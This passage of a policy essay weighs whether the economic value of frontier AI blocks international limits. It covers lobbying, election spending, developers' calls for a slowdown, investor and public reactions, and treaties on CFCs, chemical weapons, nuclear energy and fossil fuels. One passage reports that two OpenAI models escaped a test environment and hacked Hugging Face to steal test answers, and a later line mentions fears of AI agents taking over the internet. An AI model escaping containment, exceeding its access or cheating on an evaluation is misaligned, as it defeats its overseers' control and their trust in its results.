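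These figures cover only lost income, but the most valuable AI secrets also have strategic value. If better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year, as the estimate cited earlier suggests, a country that stole a year's worth of progress could train the same model with a third of the computing power. It could then build a more capable model without exceeding a limit on computation, or hide a banned project in a smaller data center. A leak from an inspection could therefore weaken the agreement.

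Inspectors would learn little about a company's methods from counting chips, but they could learn a great deal from examining the calculations. Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should separate proof of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected country should be able to check what the system collected. For example, a chip could produce a cryptographic record showing that a training run stayed below the limit without disclosing the training method. Researchers have reduced how much information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that such a system would withstand a hostile government.

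Better technology alone may not solve the problem. An analyst with a capable AI system could combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images, power use and job advertisements to work out a company's development schedule. Daley expects a cycle in which countries that fear such analysis release less data, their rivals become less certain about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement demand more intrusive inspections.

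## Companies, investors and voters for and against AI limits

Even a limit that inspectors could check would need political support at home. If a one-year delay in frontier AI cost each American $90 a year, as in the low estimate given earlier, few people would write to Congress about it, but a company that expected to lose billions would hire lobbyists. The limit would lower the risk of disaster for everyone, so no single person would have much reason to pay for a campaign in its favor. This imbalance is a third reason to believe step 4 of the objection.

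That explanation is incomplete, because AI companies do not uniformly oppose limits or reliably get their way. They spent record sums on politics in 2026, but some of the money supported regulation, and many of the candidates the industry backed lost. The heads of the leading developers also called for a slowdown.

### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the government watchdog POGO. That was 61 percent more than a year earlier, which implies about $4.7 million in the third quarter of 2025. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

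Older technology companies still spend more. Meta's $5.9 million was the highest figure for any of them in the third quarter, as Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reports. The Norwegian site digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* gives figures from the Financial Times for the first half of the year:

| Company | Federal lobbying, first half of 2026 | Change |
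|---|---|---|
| Google | about $6.5 million | little change |
| Microsoft | about $5 million | little change |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | nearly doubled |

These sums cover all of the companies' lobbying, so they do not show how much went toward opposing limits on AI. One critic told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but according to the same article, some of the companies favor more oversight.

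Spending on lobbying is also small for the industry. At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would spend $30 million a year on it. Annual American investment in AI hardware has risen by more than 20,000 times that amount since 2022. If the companies believed lobbying could stop a costly limit, they could afford to spend far more on it.

### Spending on elections

AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million toward the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, and to groups that do not disclose their donors. The center wants stricter rules on election spending.

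The donors disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic has also given millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money goes toward elections.

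The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network could claim that its money had moved the district toward its position.

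AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, and most of the Republicans they backed in the closest general election races lost. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Republicans generally did poorly that year, so AI may not have decided these races.

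The networks' spending is better evidence that AI money had become a liability. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of Leading the Future's general election money went to safe seats, which could still buy goodwill in Congress because candidates in those seats usually win. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

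### Suppliers, data-center regions and savers

Many companies depend on AI developers as customers. Anthropic has agreed to a $35 billion computing deal with Lambda and a $45 billion deal with Nscale, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). It has also committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business over ten years and pays SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month. When Anthropic's shares fell 9 percent on November 24, shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power, fell 8 percent, according to Moadel's *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (2026).

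If every developer slows down, each can keep its market share, but suppliers such as Nvidia sell fewer chips no matter who is ahead. One would therefore expect suppliers to resist a limit most strongly. Parekh (2026) recalls in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, dissented when the developers called for a slowdown in September. But the heads of Microsoft and SpaceX agreed with the developers, although both companies also sell computing power.

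Data centers bring construction work and tax revenue to a region, but many residents do not want them nearby. A Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center found that 70 percent of Americans oppose AI data centers in their local area. In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Suburban residents similarly fought Sentinel bases in the late 1960s. Members of Congress from regions with data centers therefore have less reason to defend AI, despite the construction jobs.

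Savers have a stake in AI through pension and index funds. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 3.1 percent in November 2026, its worst November since 2008, so someone with $100,000 of retirement savings in a fund that tracks the index lost about $3,100. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등* (정, 2026), an article from the Korean site iNews24, attributes the drop to doubts about the returns on AI investment, uncertainty at Nvidia and the prospect of higher interest rates. Savers have no lobby for frontier AI, but a government might still hesitate to announce a limit that could cut the value of their pensions.

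Investment gives governments a similar reason for caution. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 percent of US output next year. Martin concludes that a commercially costly decision by the leading developers would probably affect the whole American economy.

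### How the developers came to ask for a slowdown

In January 2026, Amodei described the commercial obstacle in terms close to step 4. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* called a slowdown untenable, given AI's "incredible economic and military value". He accepted that governments would have to act to some extent, but warned that their rules could destroy economic value. He thought much stronger measures should wait for better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". He also described a trap, which Quartz summarized as the trillions of dollars at stake.

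By June, Anthropic's CEO had gone further, calling for mandatory tests of advanced models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause.

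The statement followed a security breach at OpenAI. Two of its models escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them.

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower growth in AI capabilities. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and an hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis endorsed the general direction at 7 p.m.

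### What Amodei says changed

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, he writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems are increasingly able to help build their successors. The second reason is the attack on Hugging Face, which did little economic damage. But he thinks a more capable group of AI agents with similar goals could have caused a catastrophe, and he fears that such a group could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

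Neither reason involves AI becoming less valuable. Amodei still expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and to speed up economic growth. In terms of the earlier game between two countries, he has raised his estimate of the danger without lowering his estimate of the economic value.

He also thinks extra time has become more useful. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so a year or two of delay could greatly reduce the risk if they used the time well.

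Amodei proposes pacing AI development rather than halting it. He compared a speed limit on self-improving AI with Cold War treaties that capped missiles and left each country its deterrent, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason was that authoritarian states must not build it first. He therefore still has the doubts he expressed in January about restraining rival countries, and they still determine how much of a slowdown he will accept.

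### Alarm, coordination or market position

The simplest explanation for these statements is that the people making them are frightened. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in September that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, echoed the warning. A resignation is hard to see as marketing, and many of the July signers were employees whose work a limit would slow.

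A second explanation is that each company wants a limit but would lose too much by adopting it alone. Martin calls this a kind of prisoner's dilemma. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company loses more if it stands still alone than if its rival does too. Amodei likewise writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, concludes that the American executives want to maintain their market dominance. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that they were turning a temporary lead into lasting barriers and moving from "racers to rule-setters". Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies could afford tests and audits more easily than newcomers. The newspaper also noted that Amodei's essay came a day after the press revealed Anthropic's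 plans for a share offering. Zhang suggested that talk of a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like responsible leadership.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favor the companies they are supposed to restrain.

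The charge has some basis. Amodei openly wants to preserve the American lead and keep export controls on chips for China. But the rules he outlined in November would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most smaller companies would avoid the costs Liu describes. The rules would also let testers block a leading company's internal training runs, and a company that only wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for that. If the September essay was meant to help sell shares, it did not work well. AI stocks fell that week, and Anthropic's value on its first day of trading was far below the $2 trillion investors had once expected.

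For step 4, the companies' motives matter less than whether they push for or against a limit. If Global Times is right, commercial interest favors a limit, the opposite of what step 4 predicts. The trouble would come later, in negotiations with China, because a limit that appealed to American companies by locking in the American lead would be one that China would refuse on those grounds.

### What the companies did

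OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, shortly before Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The delay postponed a large source of money but did not slow the development of OpenAI's models.

Anthropic went ahead with its own offering, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion worth. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) reports that its total fundraising came to $119.5 billion. The prospectus warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the company lost $42 billion last year, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026). A company with losses that large needs investors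 to stay confident, so it has a strong reason not to slow down by much.

On November 30, eleven weeks after the first essay, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved. Parekh reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse, and that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait.

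These steps partly answer Sacks, but they are small. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months, so a six-week delay uses up an eighth to a quarter of it. He calls the measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Many safety advocates remain unconvinced by Anthropic. In November a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI developer. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

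### How investors reacted

If investors punished every delay, executives would find it hard to support a limit. Anthropic's share price gives some evidence on this, though it covers less than two weeks. The shares closed at just over $97 on November 19, their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell more than 10 percent the next day during a wider sell-off of AI stocks, and by November 24 they were below the offering price of $83.

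On November 30, when Anthropic announced the training delay, its shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45, their highest close so far. Its market value increased by $190 billion, about a thousand times what AI donors gave to political groups for the midterms.

The delay may not have caused the rise. 정 mentions that some investors were probably buying because the shares had been cheap the week before. Cybersecurity shares also rose sharply that day on news that Anthropic had found weaknesses in a type of cryptography. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gained 7.4 percent without delaying anything. The safest conclusion is that a short delay did not scare investors away.

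Investors might react differently to a binding limit on the whole industry than to one company's delay. A company that postpones one model by six weeks can still earn the profits investors expect, only slightly later. A long limit would reduce those profits for every developer and cut orders for chips and data centers. AI stocks fell in September, when all the leading developers seemed to be endorsing a slowdown, and that fall may better indicate how investors would react to an industry-wide limit.

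### Public opinion

In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that the concern crosses party lines. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

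These answers do not amount to support for a treaty. A truck driver in Minnesota told the reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and a limit on new frontier models would not stop companies from using the AI they already have. Most adults also said that economic growth was highly important, so support for a limit could shrink once opponents estimate what it would cost the economy.

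The majority is also hard to organize. The 64 percent is roughly 170 million adults, who could easily match the $180 million from AI donors by giving about one dollar each. But each person's dollar would make no noticeable difference, and most people have more pressing concerns. Few Americans think either party is better at handling AI, which makes it harder to express a preference on AI by voting for one.

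A large majority can still win when an issue becomes prominent enough. Before the midterms, legislators pressed the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning to make the most advanced AI illegal. Ballot measures on data centers let voters decide without going through legislators whom companies could lobby. But American voters cannot put similar pressure on the Chinese government, and Berkowitz saw no comparable change of mood in China.

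A treaty would be harder to pass than a ballot measure because it needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The ABM Treaty received 88 votes. If all 100 senators voted on an AI treaty, companies that opposed it could block it by persuading 34 of them, even if most voters supported it.

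## Past limits on economically valuable technologies

Governments have tried to limit several profitable technologies, with mixed results, although lost income, intrusive inspections and corporate lobbying all make such limits less likely. Ozone-depleting chemicals, the chemical industry, nuclear energy and fossil fuels are useful cases to compare because they differ in the size of the industry, whether substitutes existed, how much of the industry's value the limits left untouched, who paid, and how governments checked compliance.

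### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, make foam and clean electronics. CFCs do not burn and have low toxicity, so they were hard to replace. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes CFCs as a billion-dollar-a-year product, but many other businesses depended on them. In 1975 a spokesman for DuPont, the largest producer, estimated that CFC-related industry contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. The $8 billion was about half a percent of US output.

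DuPont at first asked the government to wait for better evidence, but consumers acted before the government did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, other companies followed, and the government then restricted CFCs in sprays. This left American factories with spare capacity, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. The company stopped funding the work in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more while CFCs were still available.

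In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. In 1986 two DuPont scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested, and that September the company came out in favor of international limits. DuPont's executives said they had simply followed the science, but Maxwell and Briscoe think profit also influenced the decision. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs, and few competitors had the research departments to develop them. But nobody would buy the substitutes unless governments restricted CFCs everywhere.

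In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Six months later a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end production by 2000.

Most of the cost fell on the companies that used CFCs, but it was small per product. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or less than 4 percent. Owners could keep their existing refrigerators and air conditioners, and recycling supplied much of the CFC needed to service them. Electronics companies, without waiting for DuPont's substitutes, switched to water-based cleaning or changed their manufacturing so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. Developing countries, which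 used less than a fifth of the world's CFCs, objected that they had not caused the problem, and richer countries set up a fund to help them.

Governments report their production and trade, and a committee of the parties reviews the figures to check compliance (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Compliance and data reporting issues*, 2026). Atmospheric measurements provide an independent check. In 2018 scientists measured unexpected emissions of one banned CFC, which they later traced largely to eastern China. The emissions then fell.

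The 198 parties that have ratified the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. A scientist said in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) that the 2025 ozone hole would have been over a million square miles larger if chlorine levels had been what they were 25 years earlier. Hydrofluorocarbons, one group of substitutes, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025* (2025).

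Governments therefore eliminated almost an entire class of products while keeping most of its value. People still had refrigerators, and the largest producers expected to earn more than before.

### The chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It also affects the wider chemical industry. American chemical manufacturers shipped $292 billion worth of products in 1991 and employed 846,400 people, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress. Those shipments equaled almost 5 percent of US GDP, but that figure overstates the industry's contribution to GDP because it includes the cost of raw materials.

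Almost every ingredient of a chemical weapon has a civilian use. For example, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink is also a precursor of mustard gas. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention sorted chemicals into three lists, or schedules, with the strictest rules for those with the least commercial value. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Overview of Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Obligations* (2006) gives the thresholds. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons monitors compliance, and its annual report, OPCW (2025), gives the number of inspections.

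| Type of chemical | Commercial use | Annual quantity that makes a site subject to inspection | Length of a routine inspection | Industry inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: chemical weapons and their final ingredients | Low or none | 100 grams | Depends on the risk | 11 |
| Schedule 2: potential weapons and other key ingredients | Low to moderate | 10 kilograms to 10 metric tons | 96 hours | 42 |
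| Schedule 3: old chemical weapons and more distant ingredients | High | 200 metric tons | 24 hours | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | High | 200 metric tons | 24 hours | 137 |

A country may keep even Schedule 1 chemicals, up to one metric ton in total, for medicine, research and developing defenses. The chemical industry lost so little that it needed few substitutes, and its main burden was paperwork. The largest American companies expected no significant increase in staff or compliance costs. The burden was heavier for small companies relative to their size, since some had never filed detailed production reports before.

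The industry's position had changed long before 1993. During the First World War some American companies made chemical weapons, and they later successfully lobbied the Senate against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of such weapons. The Vietnam War made this work embarrassing. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned over 90 percent of American production capacity, began supporting a ban in 1978. By then its members no longer made chemical weapons, and they wanted to influence the rules and expected good publicity.

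In 1991 the association and its foreign counterparts even proposed inspecting more plants than the negotiators had planned. Most producers of the dual-use chemicals were in Western countries, so wider coverage would spread the burden. The American government initially liked the idea but then worried about exposing sensitive military sites, and its negotiators narrowed the definition of plants that inspectors could visit. The Office of Technology Assessment writes that protecting national security secrets was a much greater problem in the negotiations than protecting commercial ones.

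Some businesses disagreed. In April 1997, business executives testified at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* hearing about the harm the treaty might do to American companies. The Senate approved the treaty later that month by 74 votes to 26.

The inspections are few for an industry of this size. By 2013 countries had declared about 5,400 industrial sites. At 200 inspections a year, inspectors would reach the average site about once every 27 years, though they visit riskier sites more often. A government can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none did so in 2024.

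By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile of chemical weapons, more than 70,000 metric tons of agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, which account for about 98 percent of the world's chemical industry, according to *Status of Participation*, a page from India's national authority, NACWC. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and inspectors were still trying to establish the full extent of its program when its government fell in December 2024.

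### Nuclear energy

In 1946 governments considered limiting a technology before it had a commercial market. In March a committee led by Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, published a plan for controlling atomic energy. No country had a nuclear power plant yet, but the committee expected atomic energy to have valuable civilian uses.

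The Acheson–Lilienthal report separated dangerous activities from safe ones. Under its plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that produced bomb material. Countries and companies could still run research reactors, make radioactive isotopes for medicine and, the committee hoped, generate electricity with fuel that was difficult to use in a bomb. The committee did not trust inspection alone, because if rival governments ran their own mines and fuel plants, each could prepare to build weapons while claiming to produce electricity.

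President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added penalties that no country could veto. The United States, which had about nine bombs, would give them up only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was secretly developing its own bomb, wanted the American bombs destroyed first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American proposals by 10 votes to 0, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan never took effect.

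Soviet officials complained that an international authority would interfere in their economy, but no business had profits to protect. The dispute was mainly about which side would be vulnerable and for how long. Low economic value was therefore not enough to make a limit possible.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 left much more under national control. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognized their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them, though they promised to negotiate disarmament.

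Nuclear plants supplied less than 2 percent of the world's electricity when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. They now supply about 9 percent, from more than 400 reactors in about 30 countries. A power company loses almost nothing under the treaty, and countries that don't want reactors can burn coal or gas. The treaty mainly burdens governments that give up the option of a nuclear weapon. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the United States, as a nuclear-weapon state, does not have to accept the treaty's inspections, although it has volunteered some civilian facilities.

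Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare a country's records with the nuclear material they find. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so it tries to notice if that much goes missing. These checks work better for reactors than for uranium enrichment plants, since the same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or material for a weapon. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows both reactors and enrichment, so a country can come close to building a bomb without breaking the rules. The Acheson–Lilienthal committee had wanted international ownership to prevent this.

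In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 2026 nine countries have them. Of these, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is one reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, along with alliances and the cost of a weapons program.

### Fossil fuels

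Fossil fuels provide about four-fifths of the world's energy. In 2024 the world used roughly 103 million barrels of oil a day at around $80 a barrel. That comes to $3 trillion a year, or nearly 3 percent of world output, not including coal and gas. The transport, steel and farming that depend on these fuels are worth far more.

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialized countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 percent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. Countries whose emissions were growing had to make a larger cut from their expected level. American forecasters, for example, expected the country's carbon dioxide emissions to be about a third higher in 2010 than in 1990. The American target was 7 percent below the 1990 level, so meeting it meant cutting emissions by about 30 percent from the expected level.

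Few substitutes for fossil fuels were ready in 1997. Solar power was expensive, and electric cars were rare. That year, Maxwell and Briscoe warned that the Montreal Protocol was a poor guide to climate policy. CFC users had shared a modest cost, and a few producers had expected to profit. With climate change, they wrote, the costs would be concentrated and the benefits widely dispersed.

The main problem with the Kyoto Protocol was that it left out too much of the world. It set no emissions targets for China or other developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. Five months before Kyoto, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries. Canada ratified the protocol but withdrew when it was going to miss its target. Cheating was a smaller problem, because countries reported their emissions every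 year and experts reviewed the reports. Most countries that remained bound by their targets met them, partly because heavy industry in Eastern Europe had collapsed in the early 1990s.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country made a pledge, but each chose its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose from about 24 billion metric tons in 1997 to about 38 billion in 2025.

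This is the best evidence for step 4 of the objection, that civilian value and commercial backing make limits much harder. Governments had much less military security at stake than in nuclear disarmament and could estimate each other's emissions fairly well, yet they would not accept a strict limit on something their economies depended on. Substitutes for fossil fuels have since improved. The average cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2023, and emissions are now falling in many rich countries. If economic value was the obstacle, cheaper substitutes should make stricter limits easier to accept.

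### The internet, automation and other general-purpose technologies

None of the four industries works as much like AI as computing does. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025), an article for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, compares international controls on kinetic and non-kinetic technologies. Kinetic technologies, such as aircraft and nuclear weapons, have direct physical effects, while non-kinetic technologies, such as the internet, mainly process or carry information.

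| Technology | International controls that Dumbacher lists |
|---|---|
| Internet | UN expert reports and confidence-building measures |
| Radio spectrum | Spectrum regulations and the International Telecommunication Union |
| Automation | None |
| Chemical compounds | Geneva Protocol and Chemical Weapons Convention, with an inspectorate |
| Nuclear fission | NPT and agreements between the United States and Russia or the Soviet Union |

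Automation has changed both factories and weapons since the Second World War, but no international agreement has restricted it. Dumbacher expects no such agreement on artificial general intelligence either, because its harms are hard to see and its uses are varied.

The comparison shows how lightly governments have restricted information technology, but not why. The internet and automation are also among the most valuable technologies in the world, so economic value would explain the pattern equally well. Dumbacher also overstates the case in writing that non-kinetic technologies have had informal arrangements at best, since the international radio regulations are a binding treaty. Governments accept those regulations because stations that broadcast on the same frequency interfere with each other, so the rules make radio more valuable.

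American export controls on encryption are a more direct test of whether limits survive commercial pressure. In the early 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software as a munition. Software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, online commerce needed secure payments, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. The controls were a unilateral rule rather than an agreement between rivals, but they lost support as encryption became more valuable.

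### Comparing the cases

The cases suggest a hypothesis: international limits succeed when they remove only a small or replaceable part of an industry's value.

| | CFCs | Chemicals | Nuclear energy under the NPT | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 0.5% of US output, including related industries (1975) | Shipments equal to almost 5% of US GDP (1991) | Under 2% of world electricity (1970) | About four-fifths of world energy |
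| Substitutes | Available within years, at a higher price | Hardly needed | Coal and gas for electricity | Few in 1997, many more now |
| Value left untouched | Most uses, with other chemicals or methods | Nearly all | Nearly all civilian use | Little under a strict limit |
| Who paid | Users, a little each | Companies, mostly in paperwork | Countries that gave up the bomb | Producers, workers and energy users |
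| How governments checked | Reports and atmospheric measurements | Reports and inspections | Material accounting and inspections | Emissions reports |
| Result | 99% phased out | Declared stockpiles destroyed | Nine nuclear-armed countries | Emissions up by more than half since 1997 |

The size of an industry by itself predicts little about whether it will accept limits. The chemical industry was much larger than the CFC business, and both accepted them. How much income and usefulness people lost by switching to something else mattered more. On this measure, the CFC, chemical and NPT cases support the hypothesis, and so does the failure to limit fossil fuels strictly.

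The Baruch plan failed even though it would have removed no existing commercial value and the committee tried to protect future civilian uses. A small economic loss may help a limit succeed, but it is not enough.

Whether a technology can be replaced is also easier to judge in hindsight. In the late 1970s, DuPont's scientists had found several alternatives to CFCs, but all seemed too toxic or too expensive. By 1986 the industry said it could develop substitutes within five years. The market had changed more than the chemistry, because companies now expected governments to restrict CFCs. Falkner stresses that treaties and technology influenced each other, because the companies' research determined how fast governments could tighten the rules. A limit can therefore lead companies to develop some of the substitutes that make it affordable, so an earlier estimate of its cost may be too high.

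Four cases are too few to separate the effect of economic value from other explanations. Fewer than half a dozen major companies dominated CFC production, while dozens of countries produce fossil fuels, so the number of producers could explain the different outcomes. Chemical weapons had also lost much of their military appeal by 1993. Other cases might show a different pattern, and these four are famous partly because their outcomes were so clear. They also leave out technologies that governments abandoned before an industry formed, and those might show that restraint is easier early on. The four cases are enough to refute the claim that governments never limit a valuable industry, but too few to estimate how likely a limit on AI would be.

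### The closest precedent for frontier AI

A ban on all AI would resemble a ban on fossil fuels, since AI is spreading through the whole economy and for many tasks it has no good substitute. A ban on a few harmful uses would resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention. A limit on building more capable models would fall between the two, because users would keep the AI they already have.

By the earlier estimates, a one-year delay in frontier AI would lower later American output by 0.1 percent in the low case and 2 percent in the high case. DuPont estimated that all CFC-related industry made up about 0.5 percent of output, and most of that industry survived the switch to substitutes. Losing the whole industry would have cost about as much as a five-year AI delay in the low case, and a quarter as much as a one-year delay in the high case.

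Frontier AI has some of the features that helped the Montreal Protocol. A few companies lead the industry, several of their chief executives have asked for a slowdown, and customers could keep using what they have bought. But the Montreal Protocol phased out an old product and let the companies that invented its replacement profit. A cap on AI capability would leave existing models on sale but forbid more capable ones, so developers would lose the kind of profits that persuaded DuPont to change sides. They might recover some of those profits by selling cheaper, safer or more specialized models, if the agreement allowed it. Violations would also be harder to detect, because scientists anywhere can find banned chemicals in the atmosphere and AI has no equivalent.

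The Kyoto Protocol illustrates how growth can make a fixed limit harder to accept. A cap on AI at the current level of capability would look mild when governments signed it, but the economic loss would grow each year as the permitted models fell further behind those developers could have built.

Nuclear energy in 1946 is probably the closest precedent for the AI systems that worry people most. Those systems do not exist yet, their civilian and military versions would come from the same facilities, and one country is ahead and wants to stay ahead until it can trust the controls. The main difference is that nobody had invested in a nuclear power industry in 1946, while companies will put more than $1 trillion into AI in 2026. Negotiators today would face both the mistrust that defeated the Baruch plan and the kind of economic interests that weakened Kyoto.

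## Military importance as the rival explanation

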